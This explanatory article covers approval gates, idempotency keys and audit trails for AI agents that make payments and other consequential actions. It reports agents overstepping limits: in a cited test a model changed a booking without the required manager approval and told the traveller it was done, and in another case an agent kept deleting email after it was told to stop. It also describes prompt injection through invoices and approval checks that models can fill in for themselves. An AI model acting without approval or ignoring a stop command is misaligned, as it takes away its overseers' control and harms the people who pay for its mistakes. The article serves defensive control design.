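# Human approval, idempotency keys and audit trails for actions taken by AI agents

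## What are approval gates, idempotency keys and audit trails, and why would an AI agent need them?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, often over many steps. Agents now pay invoices, send messages, change records and deploy software. Approval gates, idempotency keys and audit trails are controls on such actions. Banks, accounts departments and payment companies developed them for people and ordinary programs before AI agents existed.

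For example, an AI agent in a company's accounts department might receive a supplier's invoice, number 1187, for 4,800 euros. The agent matches it to an order and proposes to pay. A finance manager must approve the payment before any money moves.

A language model produces text, so another program has to make the payment. The model triggers it by producing a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named operation with given arguments. In this case the operation is "pay", and the arguments are the supplier's account number, the amount, the currency and the invoice number. The effect of a tool call is the change it makes outside the agent, here 4,800 euros leaving the company's account. The agent also made a tool call to look up the order, but that call had no effect.

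A consequential action is one whose effect matters to someone and is difficult or impossible to reverse. Payments often qualify. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, is an extreme case. *Wire Transfers* (2024), the FDIC's guide for US bank examiners, describes settlement there as "immediate, final, and irrevocable", although a recipient can choose to send the money back. Actions that don't involve payments can also be consequential. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, noted that the user had never explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

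Suppose an auditor reviews invoice 1187 the following spring. She needs to know whether someone with authority approved this specific payment and whether it was made only once. As an outsider, she also needs to be able to establish what happened and who decided without relying on anyone's memory.

These can go wrong separately. The manager may have approved 4,800 euros to one bank account while the money went to another. The approval may have been fine, but the connection dropped, the agent tried again and the supplier received 9,600 euros. Or the company may have paid the right sum to the right account, once, but nobody can now show who agreed to it. There are three devices because fixing one of these failures does little for the others. For example, neither a careful approval nor a complete record prevents a double payment.

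An **approval gate** is a point that an action cannot pass until an authorised person, or a delegated reviewer, has decided on it. The manager reviews the proposal, a stored description of the action with its exact arguments, before anything has happened. Once she approves, a separate component called the executor makes the payment. The executor holds the bank credentials, and the agent has no other way to make the payment. If the agent also had the bank password, it could pay without approval.

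An **idempotency key** is an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service can recognise repeats and act only once. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) defines an idempotent operation as one that can run many times without changing the result beyond the first. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but turning it up by two degrees or paying a supplier is not. The paper describes a case in which a request times out and the program that sent it doesn't know whether the server acted on it or whether it is safe to try again. The aim is for the action to take effect exactly once, even if messages are lost or repeated. The paper was a draft internet standard that expired in April 2026 without becoming a standard, but the practice doesn't depend on it, and Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and Square all have some version of the key.

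An **audit trail** is the ordered record of proposals, decisions, attempts and effects from which a third party can establish what happened. The glossary entry *audit trail* from NIST, the US standards agency, gives more than one definition. Under the looser one, an audit trail shows who has accessed a system and what operations they performed. An ordinary access log would satisfy that, but for invoice 1187 it might show that the executor sent 4,800 euros at 14:03 and nothing about the manager. The auditor needs a record that meets the stricter definition, which requires a chronological record that lets someone reconstruct the whole sequence of activities around an operation, from start to result.

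### How organisations already do this for employees

Many companies require two people to send a payment. Banks call the person who creates the request the "maker" and the person who examines and approves it the "checker" (Kayhan, 2024). In *Why Dual Approval Matters*, written for Citi's business customers, Kayhan's main argument for this arrangement is that even clever, trusted people eventually make mistakes. But she writes that the idea is still foreign to many businesses.

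Banks build approval gates into their software. Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control* lets a business set a limit for each user, above which a second user must approve the payment, or require two or three people to approve every payment. With a limit in place, a clerk might pay for stationery without approval, but a manager would have to approve a larger invoice.

Barclays' *With Dual Authorisation payments, can the second person (authoriser) amend the transaction* says that the second person can amend a payment but can't then authorise it, so somebody else has to. The bank gives no reason, but changing the amount in effect creates a new payment that nobody has checked. The rule ties approval to the specific contents of a payment, not to paying a particular supplier in general. The same problem arises when an agent rewrites its own request after a manager has approved it.

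The examiners' guide from the FDIC, which insures deposits at US banks, has examiners check whether different people originate payment orders, approve them and set access rights. Otherwise, someone who can create user accounts could create one to approve their own payments. For similar reasons, examiners check whether anyone allowed to send wires has more than one set of credentials, and whether people who have left the bank are still on the list of authorized senders. They also consider whether the bank reconciles its wires against independent sources, which is one traditional way to catch a payment that went out twice. Reconciliation finds the duplicate only after it has been sent, and on a system like Fedwire the bank then has to ask for the money back.

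*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), published by GAO, the US congressional watchdog, tells federal managers to consider separating responsibilities so that no one individual controls all critical stages of a process. Where an agency relies on AI to inform, influence or execute decisions or actions, a footnote tells management to design controls over the risks from the AI's data sources and the processing that follows. The footnote doesn't specify who should release a resulting payment.

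### Two classic statements of the principle

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, two of which describe an approval gate fairly well.

Complete mediation is the rule that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A payment system breaks the rule if it checks approvals in normal operation but resends its queue unchecked after a crash. They were also wary of reusing an earlier check to save time, because authority can change in between. If the finance manager loses her signing rights on Tuesday, a check from Monday is out of date.

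Separation of privilege means requiring two keys to open a mechanism instead of one. This is more robust because different programs, organisations or individuals can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes use this principle, as do nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. An agent that can propose a payment but can't release it holds one of the two keys. The second key adds protection only to the extent that its holder judges independently, and a manager who reads only the agent's own summary is still relying on the agent.

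A third principle on their list, fail-safe defaults, makes access depend on permission, so a gate should block the action when nobody answers. Their glossary also has a term close to "approval gate". A "prescript" is a rule that someone must follow before access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed.

In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented the other classic paper, on commercial security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which records a meeting held that October to discuss the paper, they suggested that earlier work had favoured the confidentiality needed by the defence establishment at the expense of integrity, which everyone else needed. A company wants to keep outsiders from reading its ledger, but it is in much worse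 trouble if the ledger is wrong.

Clark and Wilson's policy has three parts. Well-formed transactions let users change important data only through set procedures that keep it consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. Separation of duty divides an operation among different people, so in a purchase one might authorise the order, another record the delivery, and another authorise payment. Each procedure must also log enough information for someone to reconstruct the operation later.

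Between them, the two papers cover the approval gate and the audit trail. For the idempotency key, Jena and Dalal instead credit PayPal's and Stripe's documentation and an earlier internet draft on making a request take effect exactly once. A well-formed payment procedure would often prevent duplicates without a key, by refusing to pay an invoice that the ledger shows as settled. But this works only if the ledger is up to date, and after a timeout the company may not yet know whether to enter the payment.

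### The same request, to the same checks

The central design idea is that the agent acts as another maker, submitting the same request to the same checks as an employee would. Its proposal to pay invoice 1187 enters the same queue as a clerk's would, under the agent's own identity and subject to a limit, and the finance manager decides whether to release it.

These controls appeal largely for practical reasons: in a company that already has them, staff know how to use them and auditors know how to test them. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to handle AI security within their established frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. The agencies want each agent to be a distinct "principal" with its own cryptographic keys,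 a term Saltzer and Schroeder had used for the unit of accountability in a computer system.

When the executor enforces a limit such as "never pay more than 1,000 euros without asking", the limit holds whether or not the agent follows its instructions. Writing the limit only into the agent's instructions does not create a gate, because the agencies note that agents built on language models may bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of an objective.

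They also describe what could happen when an organisation skips the employee's path. In their hypothetical scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only on the day it goes live. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of that access, and can then alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The logs look normal because everything ran under a trusted identity. The company's mistake was to let the agent both arrange and approve payments, a combination that a bank examiner would question in any clerk.

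The agencies say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and it is doubtful that a 4,800-euro payment qualifies. In the same guidance, they recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and mechanisms to stop an agent from moving beyond low-risk work by itself. Together, these recommendations seem to support having an agent prepare the payment and a person commit the money, with much less support for an agent doing both.

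### What changes when the proposer is an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for AI agents.

Speed is the most obvious difference. Maker and checker control works partly because both are people who work at roughly the same pace. If a clerk enters forty payments in a day, a manager can review forty. An agent might propose forty within minutes, and the agencies say that agentic processes can outpace human monitoring. When that happens, either the queue grows or the manager spends less time on each item.

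A language model generates an action's arguments, such as a supplier's account number, afresh each time, whereas a conventional payment program copies the account number from the same table on every run. The agencies note that even identical prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context or changes in the environment. A correct payment of invoice 1186 is therefore weaker evidence that the agent will get invoice 1187 right than it would be for ordinary software. An agent that starts again after a timeout may also word the payment reference differently or leave out a field, and the bank may then treat the repeat as a new payment. Storing the exact proposal and resending it avoids this problem.

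The agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that a model will process, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In the agencies' example, a phishing email gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. An accounts agent could be attacked through an invoice, since the supplier, or somebody posing as the supplier, wrote it. A line in the PDF might say that the bank details have changed. Fraudsters sometimes fool human clerks this way too, but wording that fools one copy of a model will quite possibly fool the others. Security engineers call the general pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for him. An attacker who sends a false invoice needs only the company's postal or email address and no rights in its systems.

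Finally, the agent has no legal responsibility. A human maker stays honest partly because she could lose her job or end up in court, but these risks don't deter an accounts agent. Responsibility has to rest with people or with the company, and a log entry reading "approved by: accounts-agent" doesn't identify anyone the auditor can question. The agencies advise organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They also expect responsibility to be hard to trace in practice. When several agents each handle a narrow part of a task such as approving payments, fragmented logs can hide which component or design choice caused an error.

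## What stages does a proposed action pass through, from request to recorded effect?

A proposed payment passes from the agent to a policy check, then, if necessary, to the finance manager, and finally to the executor. The policy check is ordinary software that applies the company's rules to determine whether the payment can go ahead, must wait for a person or is forbidden.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program of this kind that sits between a model and its tools. Every tool call is a proposal until a policy check returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny", where "prompt" sends it to a person. The check starts with operations that the program never permits, so no later rule can allow them. If no rule matches, calls to tools that the developer marked as needing confirmation go to a person, and all other calls run. This last step conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle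 of fail-safe defaults, because a developer who forgets to mark the "pay" tool lets payments run without approval.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a work-order system for chains of stores that calculates a risk score from 0 (low) to 3 (critical) and requires approval for a score of 2 or more. The score rises by one point if the action is irreversible. It falls by one point if the action affects only one item, and by another if it stays within its own store. A high-risk tool starts at 2, so a single irreversible change in its own store scores 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 and doesn't require approval under this formula. Paying one supplier once has much the same profile, so a company that used the formula for payments should also use the separate field in Pan and Hou's tool descriptions that marks a tool as requiring approval.

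### States and transitions

The names below vary between products, and small systems have fewer states.

| State | What it means | Who or what may cause the move |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The system has stored the exact action | The agent, or an employee using the same queue |
| Awaiting decision | A person has to decide | The policy check, from proposed |
| Approved | The action may go ahead until a deadline | An authorised approver, from awaiting decision; the policy check, from proposed, if a standing rule permits the action |
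| Rejected | The action may not go ahead | The policy check, from proposed; an approver, from awaiting decision, or from approved if she changes her mind before dispatch |
| Expired | The deadline passed before a decision or before dispatch | The system clock, from awaiting decision or approved |
| Superseded | A newer proposal has replaced this one | The system, from any earlier state that is still open, when the proposer submits a replacement |
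| Dispatched | The executor has committed itself to sending the request | The executor, from approved |
| Succeeded | There is evidence that the effect happened | The executor, from dispatched, when the bank confirms; the executor or an employee, from outcome unknown, after checking with the bank |
| Failed | There is evidence that the effect did not happen | The executor, from dispatched, when the bank refuses; the executor or an employee, from outcome unknown, after checking with the bank |
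| Outcome unknown | The action may or may not have taken effect | The executor, from dispatched, after a timeout, server error or crash |
| Compensated | A second action has offset the first | The system, from succeeded, once a separately approved action, such as recovering the money, has succeeded |

The agent can create or replace a proposal but can't trigger any other transition. After a rejection, it may propose another action, which goes through the same policy check. Agentao also sends the model an instruction not to attempt the refused action by other means. This may save time, but the policy check provides the protection.

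### Four rules

The executor dispatches an action only if its approval is still live, meaning that it has not expired, been withdrawn or been superseded. It has to check this at the moment of dispatch, since hours may have passed since the manager approved the action. Microsoft's *Building an operations assistant on Azure that waits for approval* (2026) describes a small program, by the engineer Ricardo Martins, that opens incident tickets. Its backend claims an action only if the action is still pending, and it executes the copy stored on the server, regardless of what the browser sends back. LangChain, the company behind the agent toolkit LangGraph, advises builders to re-read prices, stock levels or policies after a long pause. For invoice 1187, the executor would check that nobody has already paid the invoice by hand and that the supplier's account number still matches the company's records.

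Any change to a proposal or decision creates a new record that supersedes the old one, which is left unedited. As with Barclays' rule about amended payments, an approval covers only what the approver saw. Pan and Hou save a complete snapshot of the request when it reaches the gate and resume from that snapshot, so the parameters cannot change while people deliberate. If the manager withdraws her approval, the log keeps the first entry and adds a second, since an auditor may want to know that she once agreed.

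A new attempt is safe after a definite failure, but after an unknown outcome it may pay the supplier twice. Software often fails to distinguish the two. Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers*, a manual page for its Foundry Agent Service, warns that some tool calls fail if the server takes longer than 100 seconds to respond. The call has then failed from the agent's side, but the server may still finish the payment. A crash can also leave the outcome unknown. Martins notes that a real system needs a recovery policy for actions stuck in "executing". Binko (2026), in *The Model Isn’t the Boss*, lists retrying uncertain outcomes without reconciliation among the recurring problems in Microsoft's reviews of business AI designs.

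The system saves each state change and its log entry in one database transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. Sample code in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* first writes "approved" to a log table and then separately releases the waiting action. A crash between the two steps would leave a logged approval for an action that is still waiting. Releasing the action first would be worse, because the action could then run with no record of who approved it.

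A database transaction can't include the bank, however, so the executor has to save "dispatched" before it sends the request. If it sent the request first and crashed before saving, it would restart, find an approved payment that appeared unsent, and send it again. Agentao's rule for its records fits this order. Every attempted call has a decision record, including calls that the policy check or a person refuses. Every executed call also has a start event after the decision and an end event after that. If a crash leaves a start event with no end event, the outcome has to be treated as unknown.

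### Why only the executor holds credentials

All four rules depend on the agent having no other way to cause the effect. Binko states the principle as "AI reasons; authorized services act". The agent needs permission to add proposals and read their status. Even without the bank's credentials, an agent that can write to the table of approvals could mark its own proposal as approved, and the executor would make the payment. An agent that can run commands on a computer may also be able to read any password stored there, so the executor should run under a different account and preferably on a different machine. Martins' program uses managed identities, which let the cloud platform confirm a running service's identity to other services, so the code doesn't contain long-lived keys for them.

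An instruction such as "always ask before paying" is not a reliable substitute for these stages. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a test of a similar rule in a simulated travel company. A traveller asks a support agent to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy says a manager must approve first. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It refunded money, marked the ticket as solved and told the traveller that the change was done. After further training on other tasks, the model left the booking alone in all 20 attempts, but Microsoft cautions that this result does not guarantee the next attempt.

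An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote in a post that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. She told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept executing commands. The AI Incident Database lists the case as an attempted deletion in *Incident 1542*. Losing the instruction would have mattered much less if the agent had not had permission to delete anything itself.

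Some mechanisms look more solid than an instruction but have the same weakness. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a confirmation only if the decision comes from outside the model, which rules out a "confirm = true" field that the model can fill in. By this standard, one of Jin and colleagues' own examples is doubtful. Their support agent may reply to a customer without review if the tool call carries a confidence of at least 0.9. Software enforces the threshold, but the model supplies the number, so a model misled by a malicious email can supply 0.95.

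*Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) describes three teams that each claim to require human approval. The first posts a card in a chat program, but no workflow is waiting for the answer. The second relies on a true-or-false field that the calling program fills in. Only the third has an approval gate, because its run stops before the tool call and resumes only when an identified person decides.

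### Who asked, who acted and who approved

Suppose a clerk asked the agent to work through the morning's invoices. Invoice 1187 then involves three identities: the clerk, the agent, and the manager who approves. If the agent works under the clerk's login, the log won't show which of them took an action. Microsoft's design for a policy check in front of Foundry therefore records the agent and the caller in separate fields of every request, along with a digest (a short fingerprint) of the prompt or arguments.

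The agent must not approve its own proposal. The clerk shouldn't approve it either, because she set the agent to work and would then be both maker and checker. In Martins' program, by contrast, only the person who requested an action can confirm it. That is reasonable for opening an incident ticket, where the main risk is that the model misunderstood the user or that a stranger obtained the action's number. But the rule doesn't protect against a mistaken or dishonest requester, and Martins says that high-risk changes may need separation of duties or a second operator. A company that adapted his code for payments would have to reverse the rule.

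The approver's identity also has to come from a verified login. In Martins' program, the cloud platform checks the sign-in before the request arrives, and in production the program refuses any request without an identity. Sample code often takes shortcuts here. Cloudflare's sample approval page passes the fixed name "admin" when someone clicks the button, so a builder who copied it would log every approval under that name. Cloudflare's example for several approvers stops the same user from approving twice, but it accepts whatever username the caller supplies and doesn't compare it with the requester's.

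### Waiting for hours or days

A proposal may wait hours for a manager's approval, so it has to survive restarts and software updates. Martins' sample keeps pending actions in memory, so a restart would lose them. He also limits it to one running copy, because with two, one might store the proposal and the other receive the confirmation. A shared, durable database solves both problems. Pan and Hou's agent receives a reference number for the pending approval and can process other invoices while it waits.

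The model, the prompt or the tool's definition may also change during a long wait, so OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python recommends storing a version marker with the paused run. If a new version of the "pay" tool takes amounts in cents instead of euros, a stored amount of 4,800 becomes a payment of 48 euros.

Every request also needs a deadline, and the safe default is to refuse the action if nobody answers in time. The sample program in El Bruno's *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (2026) allows five attempts of five seconds each and then denies the action. Five seconds suits someone at a terminal, but a finance manager needs hours. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a security layer for agents that also blocks the call after a timeout and adds an entry to the audit log.

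Expired approval requests are easy to mishandle. Cloudflare's basic example waits up to seven days for approval of an expense, then processes the expense without checking that an approval came back. Another example on the same page treats an empty answer as a timeout. If an expired wait does return an empty answer, the basic example would process the expense even though nobody had responded. Cloudflare's sample log table also has no value for an expired request, because it accepts only "approved" and "rejected" as decisions.

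Escalation makes a request less likely to expire just because one person is away. Cloudflare's sample schedules a reminder after four hours and an escalation to a manager after 24. The new approver needs at least as much authority as the first and must not be the requester. Lowering the standard as the deadline approaches, for example by letting any available colleague approve, would defeat the purpose of approval.

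When an action has more than one possible approver, two people can decide at the same moment. For example, a manager might approve invoice 1187 while her deputy rejects it. If the software reads the state as "awaiting decision" both times and then writes both answers, the later answer overwrites the earlier one, and the person who gave the earlier one wrongly believes it stands. The usual safeguard is compare-and-set, in which the database checks that the state is still "awaiting decision" and changes it to "approved" in one indivisible step. If the state has already changed, the second decision has no effect and the person who made it gets an error message. The executor needs the same safeguard when it moves an action from approved to dispatched, or two copies of it could both send the payment. Martins uses a lock for this, which works only inside a single process, and he says that a real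 system needs an atomic claim or compare-and-set in an external store.

### What current toolkits provide

Four widely used toolkits can pause an agent before a tool call. Their documentation differs mainly in how much of the wait that follows it covers. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript and the Python guide cover the same library for building agents, the Agents SDK.

| Toolkit | What it documents | What it leaves to the builder |
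|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pauses before tools that the developer has marked; lists pending calls with their arguments; turns the paused run into text for storage | The database, the approver's identity, deadlines, escalation and version handling |
| LangChain's LangGraph | Pauses at any point; saves the state; waits indefinitely | A durable database, the approver's identity, deadlines and escalation |
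| Microsoft Foundry Agent Service | Requires approval by default for tools on external servers; shows the tool and its arguments; stores credentials outside the application's code | The approval screen, the approval policy and the log of decisions |
| Cloudflare Agents | Waits for months or longer; supports timeouts and scheduled reminders; gives sample code for several approvers and a log | Verified identities, real notifications, and saving the log entry together with the decision |

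Foundry's default of requiring approval is unusual, given that all 16 agent SDKs that Yao and colleagues examined ship with approval off. Foundry's manual page also includes an example that sets approval to "never", so a builder who copies it turns approval off. In Microsoft's separate Agent Framework, according to *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, the agent's run ends with a request for input, and the program that called the agent has to get the person's answer and pass it back in a new run.

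OpenAI's SDK normally ties an approval to one specific call. Its "always approve" option covers every later call to the same tool in that run, even if the program saves and reloads the run. That may be fine for looking up orders, but if the manager chose it for the "pay" tool while approving invoice 1187, she would also be approving every later payment in that run without seeing it.

LangGraph accepts almost any value as the answer to a pause. A builder can require a certain format for the answer, such as a number for an amount, but this doesn't establish who sent it. LangGraph also reruns the interrupted step from its beginning, so a payment must not come before the pause in the same step. LangChain advises companies that already have an approval system to treat the answer only as a sign that somebody has come back, look up the real decision in that system, and submit a new request if anything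 has changed. This suits an accounts department well, because approvals still happen in the payment queue and LangGraph only has to wait.

### Invoice 1187 from proposal to timeout

At 09:12 the agent stores a proposal to pay the supplier 4,800 euros, and the policy check finds that this exceeds the agent's 1,000-euro limit. The proposal's state changes to "awaiting decision", with a deadline of 17:00. At 09:50 the clerk notices that the payment reference lacks the invoice number. The agent submits a corrected proposal, which replaces the first so that the manager can no longer approve the old version by mistake. The corrected proposal goes through the policy check again.

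Nobody answers, so the system sends a reminder at 13:50. The manager opens the request at 14:02, compares the account number and amount with the invoice, and approves it. Her deputy has also seen the reminder and clicks "approve" a few seconds later, but the request's state has already changed, and he gets a message that she has already decided.

At 14:03:00 the executor claims the payment. It confirms that the approval is still valid and that the ledger shows no earlier payment of the invoice, saves the status "dispatched" together with a log entry, and sends the request to the bank. No answer arrives within the 100-second limit, so at 14:04:40 the executor records the outcome as unknown. The company cannot tell from its own records whether the bank paid the supplier and the confirmation was lost, or the request never reached the bank.

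## What exactly does an approval authorise, and do agent systems honour it?

A finance manager who approves a payment of 4,800 euros for invoice 1187 at 14:02 agrees to pay that amount once, that afternoon, to the account number on her screen. Her approval doesn't cover a payment of 5,200 euros if the agent later finds a delivery charge. The software has to enforce these limits, which it can't do if it stores only her name, the time and an identifier for the tool call.

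*PCM* (2026), which describes a protocol for agents to exchange messages that a third program can verify, notes that an agent names its own calls, so a call's identifier alone doesn't establish what somebody approved. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Guarded Commits* that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what she approved or which version of the company's policy applied.

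For invoice 1187, the stored approval would need roughly these contents:

| Part of the approval | For invoice 1187 | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and exact arguments | Pay 4,800 euros to the supplier's full account number, for invoice 1187 | The money goes to another account, or the amount changes |
| Version of the proposal | The second, with the corrected payment reference | The executor runs the version that the clerk had found faulty |
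| Request identifier | A number that the system uses only once | One approval covers a second, identical payment |
| Expiry time | 17:00 the same day | Somebody finds the approval weeks later and it still works |
| Conditions | The invoice is unpaid, the supplier is not blocked, and at least 5,000 euros will remain in the account | The payment goes ahead although the facts have changed |
| Approver and policy version | The manager's verified identity and the payment rules in force | An auditor can't tell whether she had the authority |

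PCM's basic check compares the tool and its arguments, so one approval covers every message that asks for the same tool with the same arguments. The invoice number distinguishes invoice 1187 from another bill for 4,800 euros, but the check cannot distinguish two attempts to pay invoice 1187. For approvals that should work only once, *PCM* calls for a unique request identifier or a separate grant of authority with its own limits and expiry.

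### The fingerprint of a proposal

Software usually ties an approval to exact content with a hash, a short value calculated from data. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit in the input gives a completely different one. Designers choose hash functions that make it impractical to find a second input with the same hash.

The system first writes the proposal with its fields in a fixed order and its numbers in a fixed format, because "4800" and "4800.00" would otherwise give different hashes for the same payment. It then hashes this version, shows it to the manager and stores the hash with her decision. Just before sending, the executor recalculates the hash from the payment it is about to make. If one digit of the account number has changed, the two hashes differ and the executor blocks the payment.

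A change to the payee or the amount needs a new decision, because these are the main things the manager judged. This applies even to a change from 4,800 to 4,750 euros, which a person might accept, because the executor can't tell an agreed discount from an error. A wrong digit in the account number puts the whole sum at risk. When small differences are normal, for example because of bank charges, the manager can approve "up to 4,850 euros", and the hash then covers that limit too.

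In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the executor checks four conditions, one of which is the hash comparison. The program must also have passed through the right kind of approval on the route it took to the action, and the decision must fall under the policy version that the system fixed at the start. The fourth condition covers the reuse of old decisions. The system may reuse a person's approval if the new request exactly matches the approved one, the policy version is the same, and the reviewer's authority is still valid. It still writes a new record for the new action. Reuse suits a repeated translation better than a repeated invoice payment, which is usually a mistake.

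If the approver edits the request, the design stores hashes of the original, the change and the result, and the executor accepts only the result. A company that wants two people involved in every payment should instead follow Barclays' rule and send the edited version to someone else for approval.

The evidence for this design is still limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, and reproduced the recorded hashes wherever the data included them. They didn't compare the design with a working approval system, so they describe the result as evidence of feasibility.

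A matching hash shows only that the fields included in it are unchanged. It can't detect a change to any other field, or an account number that was wrong from the start. Anyone who can rewrite both the proposal and the stored hash can also make them match, which is another reason not to give the agent access to the table of approvals.

### The European precedent: dynamic linking

European payment law has applied the same idea to bank customers since September 2019. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which a customer confirms her identity with at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

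For remote payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code. The bank must also protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer. This last duty addresses a general weakness of approvals, that the action shown on the screen can differ from the action the system executes.

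The law leaves the method fairly open. Some hardware tokens accept only digits, but an IBAN, the international form of an account number, also contains letters. In its answer *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the European Banking Authority says that a bank may put only a meaningful part of the IBAN into the code, or none of it, provided that it meets Article 5 in some other way. A company that builds its own approval gate has no such hardware to accommodate, so it should include the whole account number.

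Dynamic linking binds banks and other payment firms. It doesn't govern a manager's decision in her company's own queue, so it is more a precedent for agents' approvals than a rule about them. Article 17 also lets payment firms skip strong customer authentication on dedicated corporate payment channels if the authorities are satisfied that these are at least as secure. An executor that pays invoices automatically may well use such a channel. The bank might then never ask for a linked code, and the company's own hash check would have to link the approval to the payment.

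The Council of the EU's (2026) compromise text for a new Payment Services Regulation, which would replace the current law, still requires banks to link remote payments dynamically to a specific amount and payee. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. Parliament's second reading was still to come, so the regulation was not yet law.

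The law firm Osborne Clarke expects disputes over payments by agents to focus increasingly on whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove it. Dynamic linking covers the payee and amount, but the timing has to come from the expiry time in the company's own record.

### Checking again at the moment of execution

A matching hash shows that the payment is the one the manager approved, but she might no longer approve it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that blocks a supplier after somebody has approved payment of its invoice. The account number and the amount haven't changed, so a hash of the arguments still matches. The paper's program, EffectMatch, also ties the approval to the current state of the task, the revision of the agent's plan, the policy and an expiry time, so the old approval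 stops working once the company blocks the supplier.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' executor instead checks the decision against the policy version that the system fixed when the transaction began. This makes the record easier to audit, but if the company tightened a rule at noon, the change wouldn't by itself stop a payment whose transaction began at nine. For payments, it seems safer to check the current policy as well.

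An approval should state the facts that matter in a form that software can test. For example, the executor can check "at least 5,000 euros must remain", but "only if we can afford it" is too vague. Cancelling an approval whenever anything changes would be impractical, because a company's bank balance changes every time a customer pays.

Suppose the account holds 12,000 euros when the manager approves the payment of 4,800. Paying it would leave 7,200, well above the minimum. But if another payment of 3,000 euros goes out first, the balance falls to 9,000, and paying the invoice would leave 4,200, which is below the minimum. The executor then has to stop and ask for a new decision. It also has to prevent two simultaneous payments from both passing the check against the same balance. A common solution is to reserve the money in the company's own ledger in the same indivisible step as the check.

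EffectMatch also uses up the approval before it sends anything, and the approval stays used even if the program crashes immediately afterwards. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for setting out what an agent may do, each approval similarly permits one exact operation with exact arguments and is used up even if the tool fails. This is cautious but inconvenient, because the manager can be asked to approve the same request again after a harmless failure. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the executor retry under the same approval, with an idempotency key to prevent a second effect.

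An approved action can also have unexpected effects. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid in a database, but an automatic rule in the database also creates a notification. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed and compares the list with what the application approved. It finds the extra notification and undoes both changes. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct execution and blocked every incorrect one that the researchers tried.

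That method requires holding the change open while the program inspects it. A database allows this, but a company can't usually hold a bank transfer half-finished. For outside services, EffectMatch can only record that the result differs or is uncertain, and stop the work that depends on it.

### Partial approval, batches and withdrawal

A manager who receives four invoices may want to pay only three. The simplest solution is to give each invoice its own proposal and hash, so that she makes four decisions. If she thinks the company owes only 3,000 of the 4,800 euros, she should reject the proposal and let the agent submit another. The system Pan and Hou describe returns the approver's reason with the rejection, so the agent can use it when revising the proposal.

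Some actions make sense only together. An agent might propose to cancel a hotel booking and make a new one elsewhere. If a manager approves the cancellation but rejects the new booking, the traveller has no hotel. The agent should state this dependency in its proposal, and the executor shouldn't start until it has both approvals.

Free-text answers are risky here. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, can ask a reviewer for written feedback. If the developer has listed possible outcomes, such as "approved" and "rejected", a language model then matches the feedback to one of them. A reply such as "Yes, but only the first two invoices" fits neither. A form with a separate choice for each invoice removes the need for a model to interpret the reply.

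Companies often pay many invoices in a single file, and European law lets a payer authorise the whole batch at once. The authentication code must be specific to the total amount and the payees. Malta's central bank asked how this could work when a file might contain thousands of account numbers. The EBA replied in *Dynamic Linking for batch payments* that the bank has to link the code to every payee, and that changing, adding or deleting any IBAN must invalidate the code, though this doesn't ensure that anyone reads the file before approving it.

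However, the batch rule mentions only the total amount. If a file pays 4,800 euros to one supplier and 1,200 to another, somebody could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees. A company's own hash should therefore cover every line of the file.

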